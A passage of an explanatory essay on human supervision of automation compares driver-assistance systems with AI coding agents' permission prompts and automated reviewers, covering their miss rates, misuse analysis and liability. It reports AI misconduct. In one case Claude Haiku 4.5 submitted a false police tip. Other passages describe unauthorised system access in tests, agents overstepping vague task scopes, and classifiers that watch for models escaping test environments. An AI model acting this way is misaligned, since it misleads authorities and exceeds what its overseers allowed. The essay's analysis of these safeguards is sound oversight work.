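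Designers could also give careful supervisors more freedom, as employers do with new staff, but time spent with a system is a poor measure of care. The Volvo drivers in groups A and B grew more distracted within four weeks, when a scheme based on mileage might have begun to allow them more freedom.

A clean record is weak evidence of careful supervision because it may reflect only luck. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves 100 actions without reading any has a 90% chance of never encountering a dangerous one. A lockout has a firmer basis because it follows a lapse that the system has detected.

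Demonstrated skill is a more promising test. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, better programmers fixed more of the hidden defects, but people with more experience of agents did not. A company could therefore grant freedom to users who catch planted errors like those they will have to look for. But a score based on a few planted errors is imprecise, and a user who passes may be less careful afterwards.

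The freedom an agent gains when its user passes tests should therefore expire unless the user keeps passing them. It should apply first to actions that are easy to undo, because mistakenly trusting a user with those does little harm. No practical number of test items would justify letting an agent empty a bank account unsupervised.

### Usefulness, workarounds and competition

Limits can make a product less useful. Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxing takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. But a firm boundary can replace many small interruptions. In the title of *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic promises a tool that is "more secure and autonomous", and in its sandboxing guide it argues that an agent can work more freely inside boundaries set in advance.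 This approach suits a coding project whose files sit in one folder better than an email assistant, which mostly deals with outsiders.

People also find ways around limits. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments. In this mode, users normally still see a prompt before Claude Code deletes critical folders, but they can now turn that prompt off with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions". A BlueCruise driver who leaves the mapped highways can continue in hands-required mode.

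A limit can be useful even if a determined owner can remove it. It should be hard to remove by accident, and the agent should not be able to remove it at all. A project's own settings files cannot turn on Claude Code's permissive mode, and companies can disable that mode for their staff. Ford's emergency braking turns back on the next time the car starts, so a driver who switches it off in a moment of impatience does not disable it permanently. People also have less reason to bypass limits that fit their ordinary work.

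A carmaker that restricts its system may lose customers to one that doesn't. Slides published by ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, list carmakers' requests to allow hands-off driving, use on more types of road, and manoeuvres that the car starts itself. Rules that apply to every carmaker can remove the advantage of having the loosest limits, but carmakers can also press for looser rules.

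Regulation 171 has since moved towards those requests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records the adoption of a new series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the draft covered manoeuvres that the car starts itself, both away from highways and during hands-free driving, and stronger driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a separate proposal that would still limit hands-free driving to highway-like roads and speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

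At a meeting in January 2026, Norway's delegate welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms brought these systems too close to full automation. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round had added new uses and was not meant to correct safety faults. The chair of the wider working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

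## Replacing the human approver with an automated reviewer

Capability gates suit actions that are always or never acceptable, but many of an agent's actions, such as deleting a project branch, are acceptable only in some circumstances. Coding agents used to leave most of these decisions to the user. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began offering a second model that makes these decisions instead.

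Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview in March and still recommended using it in isolated environments. By November, the feature was the default on every plan.

### From proposed action to verdict

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a fixed order of checks. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Ordinary reads and edits within the project then run without review, and nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer.

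The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile text from a file or web page. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that also received the explanations and results was worse at catching overreach.

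The disadvantage is that the reviewer often cannot check facts. Suppose a user on a shared computing cluster says "cancel my job", and the agent lists the jobs, picks the one with the closest name and tries to delete it. The reviewer sees the request and the delete command but not the list, so it cannot tell whose job it is. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so the reviewer should block the command.

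Each review has up to two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model looks at the same record again and reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some actions that the filter had rightly blocked, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases of overreach.

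A block doesn't normally interrupt the user, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, three given actions would all be falsely blocked about once in 16 million times, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always have a common cause. The user has to work out whether the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do or the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, which Anthropic's documentation describes as the usual reason.

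### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers only actions that need permission to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it also receives the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier commands, and it can run read-only checks. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent's turn.

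*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and in four of the seven cases it refused, the agent found a safer way to continue. The user therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

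The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This shows that it rarely interrupts work, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment, because people approve nearly everything. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

### Error rates from different samples

In August Anthropic reported that auto mode's reviewer had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in its experiment with paid testers. Two outside groups found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with a clear goal but deliberately vague limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The table covers only Claude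 Code.

| Published | What the reviewer had to stop | Size of sample | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, by Anthropic | Real overreach in its employees' sessions | 52 actions | 17% |
| March, by Anthropic | Invented attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 actions | 5.7% |
| April, independent | Actions beyond the permitted scope of a vague task | Part of a set of 253 actions | 81% |
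| August, by Anthropic | Clearly dangerous planted commands | 1,053 cases | 11% |
| November, independent | Actions beyond the permitted scope of a vague task | 24 actions | 54% |

Averaging these figures would be misleading. Combining the 52 real actions with the 1,053 planted commands gives a miss rate of 11.3%, almost the same as for the planted commands alone, because there are 20 times as many planted commands. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real actions were plausible steps towards something the user wanted. The 52 also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

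Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, and do not consider the two results contradictory. More than a third of the changes in their test were edits to project files, which skip review. Among the actions it did judge, the reviewer still missed 70% of those it should have stopped. Results can also vary between runs. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's reviewer three times on the same 24 actions, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

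Anthropic's August results also include a comparison of sessions instead of actions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. This is encouraging because it comes from real use, but it isn't a miss rate. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have worked differently from those who approved actions manually. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower if the systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if it prevented no harm. A model, not a person, graded the severity of the harm.

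### How much a person adds

The experiment with 1,053 testers allows a more direct comparison, because the reviewer judged the same commands as the testers. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The number of commands that both allowed and the number that both blocked can be calculated from the totals for each side.

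| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either of them could stop a command, the share stopped would be

combined detection rate = r + (1 − r) × m

where r is the reviewer's detection rate and m is the share of the reviewer's misses that the person catches. Here that is 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052, or 89.6%. Adding the person to the reviewer raises detection by only 0.6 percentage points, while adding the reviewer to the person raises it by 76 points.

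If the testers' errors had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They caught six, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference if each of the 1,053 cases involved a different command. But many testers may have seen the same command, in which case a few unusual commands could explain the result.

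The testers added little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands of any kind. Even if their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, 16 extra catches would have brought detection to only 90.5%. A person who caught 60% of the reviewer's misses would raise detection to 95.6%.

### The same company on both sides

A company that supplies both the agent and its reviewer decides how to balance missed dangers against needless blocks. Customers notice a needless block right away but may never learn that the reviewer let something dangerous through. Anthropic's second look more than doubled the misses among the 52 real cases but led to far fewer false blocks. That may well be the right choice, because a tool that blocked one harmless action in twelve would push many users to turn off the checks. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports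 that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes.

In one of the outside tests Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts to hijack its latest models through malicious content succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models without the reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of how much the reviewer helps. Willison, who agrees that constant prompts do not keep people safe, asked for more independent confirmation.

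The reviewer may also repeat the agent's mistakes, because two models from the same company may misread a request in the same way. Yang and colleagues compared nine models as reviewers and found miss rates from 29% to 87%. Even the model that best separated permitted from forbidden actions blocked 30% of the permitted ones. Replacing each product's reviewer with a stronger model from the same company did not reliably help.

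Missing information explains more of these errors. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer from another company would not have had that information either.

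When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, miss rates for the three products fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Agents that received the sentence from the start proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete, but a user's instructions will often leave something out.

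Automated reviewers can make mistakes even when they have been given the rules. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Even with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions even though it had rated them as poorly authorised, usually because the possible harm seemed small or reversible.

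A reviewer, like a user, sometimes cannot tell what a command will do by reading it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose running each command in a sandbox first, letting the reviewer judge the actual changes, and undoing them if the reviewer objects.

### A backstop that does not need the driver

The closest equivalent in a car is automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the driver is watching. The finding that collision warnings and emergency braking together halved rear-end crashes is a good precedent for this kind of protection. But a person was generally still driving those cars, whereas an automated reviewer takes over approval from the user. The precedent therefore supports adding a reviewer more strongly than it supports removing the person.

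Emergency braking can also fail at the same moment as the automation it backs up. In San Antonio, neither the Ford's cruise control nor its emergency braking responded to the stationary Honda. An automated reviewer can similarly miss an agent's mistake when both lack the same information.

Once the prompts are gone, users may stop looking at what the agent does. Testers missed 910 of the planted commands and the reviewer missed 116, so a user who switched from prompts to the reviewer could give the agent nearly eight times as much work before the same number of dangerous commands got through. Some users may give it that much. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight. People review the finished code in the morning, which can catch bad code but is too late to stop a harmful command.

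The few requests that still reach the user may get more attention, since a prompt that appears three times in 10,000 actions is not routine. But the user may have been away for hours and have to work out what the agent was doing, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described.

### Users who read every prompt

Careful experts could be worse off with auto mode. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. On commands like the planted ones, a person who caught 95% would let through fewer than half as many as the automated reviewer. An expert may also know things that no automated reviewer can find in the session, such as which files a colleague still needs. It is unclear how many users are this careful, because the experiments on human approval did not test experienced developers protecting their own live systems.

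These users can combine the two methods. They can write "ask" rules that make Claude Code ask for their approval before it runs particular commands, such as those that change a live database, and leave the rest to the automated reviewer.

A default setting, however, also applies to people who never write such rules. Anthropic still recommended in its August announcement that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it warns in its documentation against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations. This advice protects only people who read it and keep following it.

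Auto mode gives everyone else some protection. By default, the reviewer blocks releases to live systems and many destructive commands. Where the rules allow a user to lift one of these blocks in conversation, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking "allow". For example, a user who tells the agent that it can overwrite a project's history also has to say which branch.

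## How designers can predict and track misuse

A company must choose an agent's limits and default settings before it knows how customers will behave. It can still predict much of their behavior, because most lapses are ordinary and have already occurred with other products. ISO 21448, the standard on vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, includes a method for identifying such lapses, and little of the method is specific to cars.

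The analyst first lists everything the user must do for the system to be safe. For a Level 2 car, the list includes choosing a suitable road, watching it, noticing when the automation fails and taking over. The analyst then considers how an ordinary person might fail at each task. The person might not notice or understand something, might misjudge it, or might do the wrong thing, by accident or on purpose. For each failure, the analyst identifies a situation that would make it dangerous and works out how harm could follow.

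Tesla drivers had to notice when Autosteer had turned off but cruise control was still on. An analyst could have predicted, before Tesla sold the first car with Autosteer, that some drivers would fail to notice and crash.

Some of the tasks, such as keeping an agent's permission settings narrow, are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as supervision.

### Design out, guard, warn

Safety engineers prefer safe design to guards, and guards to warnings, because each depends more on the user than the one before. An agent with no access to payroll data cannot leak it, whatever its user does. A guard, such as a spending cap, leaves the hazard in place but contains it until somebody raises the cap. A warning works only when people notice, understand, believe and obey it. If each of those four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, the warning would work about 41% of the time.

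For this purpose, an approval prompt is a warning rather than a guard. Nothing happens until the user clicks, but the prompt protects only a user who reads it. In a car, the chime that reminds a driver to look up is a warning, and the lockout that follows is a guard.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies similar principles to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to update the assessment with data they collect after release. It ranks remedies in nearly the same order as the engineers do, with information and training last. Providers must also test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

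Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of this tendency. Awareness may do little, since telling people about the effect of rare hazards made no detectable difference in Song and Wolfe's small experiment. Article 9's tests look more useful against complacency, because a provider could make a minimum detection rate one of its thresholds.

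The act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, neither article is binding as of December 2026. An agent that pays a small firm's invoices probably falls outside the high-risk category anyway, but its maker could use both articles as a checklist.

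### A bookkeeping assistant

Suppose a software company is about to sell an agent that reads invoices from a firm's email, prepares the payments and sends each one to the office manager for approval. The firm pays about 400 invoices a month, and the manager approves them in weekly batches of about 100. According to the manual, she should open each invoice before approving its payment.

The table lists some lapses the company should expect. Its detection rates come from people's behavior in earlier studies of agents, but the remedies are invented.

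| Predictable lapse | Harm | Assumed detection rate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks through a payment with a misread amount | Overpayment | 5%, as for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts | Guard: hold any payment that doesn't match the purchase order |
| Approves an invoice the firm has already paid | Double payment | 17%, as for beginners looking for hidden defects in code | Guard: block repeated invoice numbers |
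| Accepts new bank details from a fraudster | Loss of the whole payment | 5%, because the request looks routine | Design out: give the agent no means of changing bank details |
| Turns on "approve all" before a busy week | Nobody checks anything | 0% | Guard: cover only known suppliers and small sums, and expire after a week |
| Checks only the agent's own monthly summary | Errors stay hidden | 0% for errors the summary leaves out | Design out: build the summary from the bank's records |

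The company also has to allow for managers who switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts off. If a quarter of payments go through without a prompt, and managers catch 5% of the errors in the rest, the overall detection rate is 0.75 × 5%, or about 4%.

These borrowed rates may be too low. A manager spending her employer's money has more reason to care than a paid tester in a practice environment, and a strange invoice may be easier to recognise than a dangerous command. The company could measure the rate in a pilot by showing 200 customers one planted bad invoice each, which would give a result accurate to within about three percentage points if the true rate were 5%. Until then, the borrowed rates are a better guess than the manual's assumption that managers open every invoice.

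### A release test

The product should be acceptably safe at the level of supervision its users actually give. To test this, the company needs to decide what loss is acceptable before it sees the results. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of $2,000 a year per customer. The agent makes 4,800 payments a year and gets one in 400 wrong, which is 12 errors. An uncaught error costs $2,000 on average, so the expected loss is the expected number of uncaught errors times $2,000.

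| Version | Errors reaching the manager | Detection rate | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedies, manager follows the manual | 12 | 95% | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| No remedies, realistic manager | 12 | 4% | $2,000 | $23,040 |
| With remedies, realistic manager | 2 | 4% | $600 | $1,152 |
| With remedies, nobody checking | 2 | 0% | $600 | $1,200 |

The first version passes only in theory. With the remedies, the product passes even if the manager never reads a prompt, so its safety no longer depends on her attention. If it needed a detection rate of 50% to pass, the company would have to restrict the agent further or make it more accurate, since rewriting the manual would not help.

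The company should also set a limit on the worst single loss, because a rare disaster can have little effect on the average. A fraud that costs $40,000 once in 20 years adds only $2,000 a year to the expected loss, but it could put a small firm out of business.

A product that passes a test may not pass it later, because people change how they use it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of Claude Code users with standing permission rules for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models don't fully explain it. A detection rate measured at launch could be badly out of date within a year.

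### What the two Fords recorded

Tracking misuse after release requires records of what the system and its supervisor were doing, and the Fords in the 2024 crashes kept few. In San Antonio, the module that ran BlueCruise did not record the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the module had not recorded the crash. A separate stream of data to Ford ended five and a half minutes before impact.

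The module in the Philadelphia car recorded the crash, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds before impact. That was too short to show how the car ahead moved before it swerved away. To retrieve some of the data, investigators needed Ford's help, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without that help, the NTSB and the police could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

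Almost all new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves readings such as speed from just before a crash. In 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20, but the rule still doesn't cover automation. The NTSB had been asking for automation data since the 2017 Williston investigation. NHTSA planned to consider requiring it but dropped the plan in 2025. According to the NTSB, the European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash. The San Antonio car kept a detailed record of its driver's glances for only the last five seconds.

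In a 2026 recommendation to NHTSA, the NTSB asked for records of when the automation was available, when the driver switched it on or tried to, what alerts it gave, and which systems had faults. The alert records are the most useful for studying misuse because they show what the driver had a chance to notice.

### Crashes the maker never hears about

NHTSA's Standing General Order, the 2021 rule on crash reports, works only if the carmaker learns of the crash. According to the NTSB, carmakers must report a Level 2 crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was involved, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle needed towing.

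About 74% of the reports began with telematics, the data that cars send to their makers, and another 12% began with complaints and claims. Around the time of the two fatal crashes, Ford had filed 17 reports. Only one came from telematics, and it involved a test vehicle. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically after the crash, but the data it sent Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active. Ford's system also did not transmit whether the airbags had inflated.

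More than half of 2023 models from nine large carmakers had lane centring, yet nine companies had each reported fewer than ten crashes by the end of 2025. Some of these companies may have very safe systems, but others may not have found out about crashes that happened while their systems were in use.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Agents are easier to record than cars because nearly everything they do passes through software that can save it, but someone still has to search the records.

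On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no such description.

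The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police said they learned of it on 7 October and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) notes that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. Unlike Ford, which had too little data about its crashes, Anthropic had the evidence for ten weeks without knowing it.

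The test instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. Submitting a form is one of the most obvious things an agent can do on a web page, so a task-by-task analysis should have identified the risk, even though few people would have predicted a false witness statement. The test's designers could then have blocked submissions entirely. The harm was small, partly because of a spam filter run by someone outside Anthropic.

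Anthropic had earlier scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August, while assembling records for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth case, from January, among them. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious.

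A late discovery matters more when an error repeats:

harm before discovery = harm per day × days until discovery

If the bookkeeping agent paid a weekly $150 subscription twice each time, the firm would lose about $1,500 in 72 days. Comparing the payments with the bank statement every Friday would limit the loss to about $150.

### What agent makers disclose

Anthropic has since added faster checks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who doesn't need to respond quickly because the action has already stopped. Anthropic also built tools that blocked every incident from its October report in testing, but this was a weak test because the developers already knew what to look for. In the meantime,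 it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, and is adding more frequent reports like that one. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. These disclosures are useful, but the companies largely choose what to include, and most of the incidents come from their own tests. The disclosures reveal little about how often customers stop supervising. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's October disclosure showed the need for independent verification.

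A useful record of each payment by the bookkeeping agent would contain the text of the prompt, whether the manager opened the invoice, how long she took to answer, which settings were on and any later correction. From these records the company could track how many customers use "approve all" and how many planted invoices they catch, then repeat the release test whenever either figure gets much worse. Suppliers also need an easy way to report a wrong payment, because outsiders sometimes notice a failure before the maker does.

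### Unforeseen uses and privacy

Designers can't foresee every use, but the remedies don't require them to. A $500 cap limits the loss from a misread invoice, a fraud or a mistake nobody has thought of. Fixing known problems can also help with unknown ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and showed Anthropic the ones that Anthropic's automated reviewer had missed. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. These attacks were deliberate, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary lapses.

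The main reason to track use after release is that a company can't be blamed for failing to predict truly strange misuse, but it can be expected to notice after the first few cases.

Much of the tracking can be done without seeing a firm's invoices, which would raise privacy objections because they reveal a lot about its customers, staff and finances. The maker can count how many prompts a manager approved within two seconds and never see what she paid for. The full record can stay with the customer, who would share it only after something went wrong. Crash recorders similarly keep a short stretch of data and overwrite it unless there is a crash, though in the Fords that stretch was too short.

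When a company needs to study content, it can limit who reads it. Anthropic had a model classify Claude Code sessions through a privacy-preserving tool and compared the results with automatic records of whether code had changed. The two agreed for more than 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. For its study of harm in flagged sessions, Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. This protects everyone else, but people who agree may work differently from those who refuse, so the figures may not represent all users.

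An employer could also use the records to discipline managers. That would be unfair to someone with 100 invoices to approve in an afternoon. It would also make the data unreliable, because a manager who knew her boss was timing her would soon learn to leave each invoice open for ten seconds. The company should therefore use the records to improve the product and keep individual scores from employers.

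## Who is responsible when supervision predictably lapses

A company may predict how its customers will lapse in supervising a product and still sell it unchanged. If someone is then hurt, a customer has been careless, but the company knew that some customers would be. Courts divide the cost under rules that vary by jurisdiction and reflect older disagreements about blame.

### Rival views of blame

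The most familiar view blames the supervisor. A driver who turns on a Level 2 system accepts a clear duty to watch the road, and can meet it by looking up or turning the system off. On this view, a driver who lapses is still to blame even if many other drivers lapse too. Speeding is also common and predictable, but that does not excuse a speeding driver who kills someone.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame often lands on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the controls can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

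Another view starts from who could have prevented the harm. If a maker can foresee a lapse and cheaply prevent it, the maker shares responsibility, whatever the user agreed to. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into a formula. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly deleting files worth $5,000 to their owner. Making deletions reversible is then worth up to $5 per user per year. If it costs the maker $1, the maker should do it. The user could prevent the same loss by reading every approval prompt, but 200 prompts a day would take most of an hour.

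### A sleeper, a tired driver and 200 prompts

Suppose a driver covers the cabin camera and goes to sleep on the highway. Under the duty view, he is plainly to blame, because he knew what he had to do and deliberately made it impossible. He is not a moral crumple zone, since he had control of the car and gave it up. Under the prevention view, the maker is also responsible if the car keeps driving with its camera covered. Withholding assistance when the camera is covered would be a small burden, and UN Regulation 171 already forbids assistance from starting in that condition.

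A tired driver who is trying to watch the road is harder to blame. He doesn't choose to let his attention fade, and if people cannot stay alert for hours with nothing to do, it is unfair to blame them for failing. On the duty view, he can still be at fault for an earlier choice, such as setting out tired or not stopping for a rest, but that is a lesser fault than deciding not to look. Elish's account fits this driver best, because the maker gave him a job that people do badly.

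A user who clicks through 200 prompts in a day could have read any one of them, but could hardly have read them all carefully. On the duty view, she is to blame for approving the deletion of a client's files, provided the prompt showed what would happen. If it showed only the name of a script, reading it would not have helped, and she resembles Elish's operator, who has the formal power to refuse but no real control. The prevention view puts much of the responsibility on the maker, which decides how many prompts to show and whether deletions can be undone.

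The prevention view leads to sensible conclusions about the maker in all three cases, but it can't explain why the sleeper has done something worse than the tired driver, since the maker could have helped prevent both lapses. We need the duty view to explain that difference.

### Sharing blame without shrinking it

Blaming either the maker or the driver more does not mean blaming the other less, though people often argue about these cases as if it did. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and a pharmacist fills the prescription without checking it, either of them could have saved the patient, and the pharmacist's carelessness does not make the doctor any less careless.

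Compensation works differently because the victim's loss is a fixed sum and somebody has to bear all of it. A jury that finds a driver 67% responsible is dividing that loss, and does not have to believe he was a third less careless than if he had crashed an ordinary car.

A maker's conduct can reduce a driver's blame only by changing what the driver knew or was able to do. If advertising convinced him that the car would stop by itself, he has a partial excuse. Learning after the crash that the maker could have locked him out does not excuse him.

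### Prosecuting the supervisor

Prosecutors have mostly charged the people supervising these systems rather than the companies. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death, but in 2020 they charged the test operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The safety driver is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. She had more control than the term implies, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But only she was charged, although the NTSB had also faulted Uber's oversight.

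Private owners have faced charges too. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation.

Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Phone records or a cabin video may be enough to prove a driver's guilt, but proving that a company's designers were criminally reckless means reconstructing years of decisions by many people. Who is charged therefore depends on what prosecutors can prove as well as whom they think is to blame.

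### Defects, warnings and comparative fault

Someone who sues for damages needs less proof, because they only have to show that a defect more likely than not contributed to the injury. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out Florida's version of the rules. Many other states have similar rules.

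Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The risk-utility test resembles Hand's formula.

Foreseeable misuse matters under both. A maker has to allow for predictable misuse of its product, but the law does not make it "an insurer of all foreseeable accidents". Most of the argument is about how careless a customer the maker must plan for.

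A maker can also be liable for failure to warn if a missing or inadequate warning led to the injury. It has no duty to warn of an obvious danger or one the user already knows about. A user who never read the warning usually cannot base a claim on its wording, unless the maker's own fault kept them from reading it.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share of the damages, so an injured bystander may not be fully compensated if the driver has little money.

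### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call to an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

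The case against McGee was strong. He told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it would not stop for signs. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit on that road. About a minute before the crash, the display had shown a message that the cruise control would not brake.

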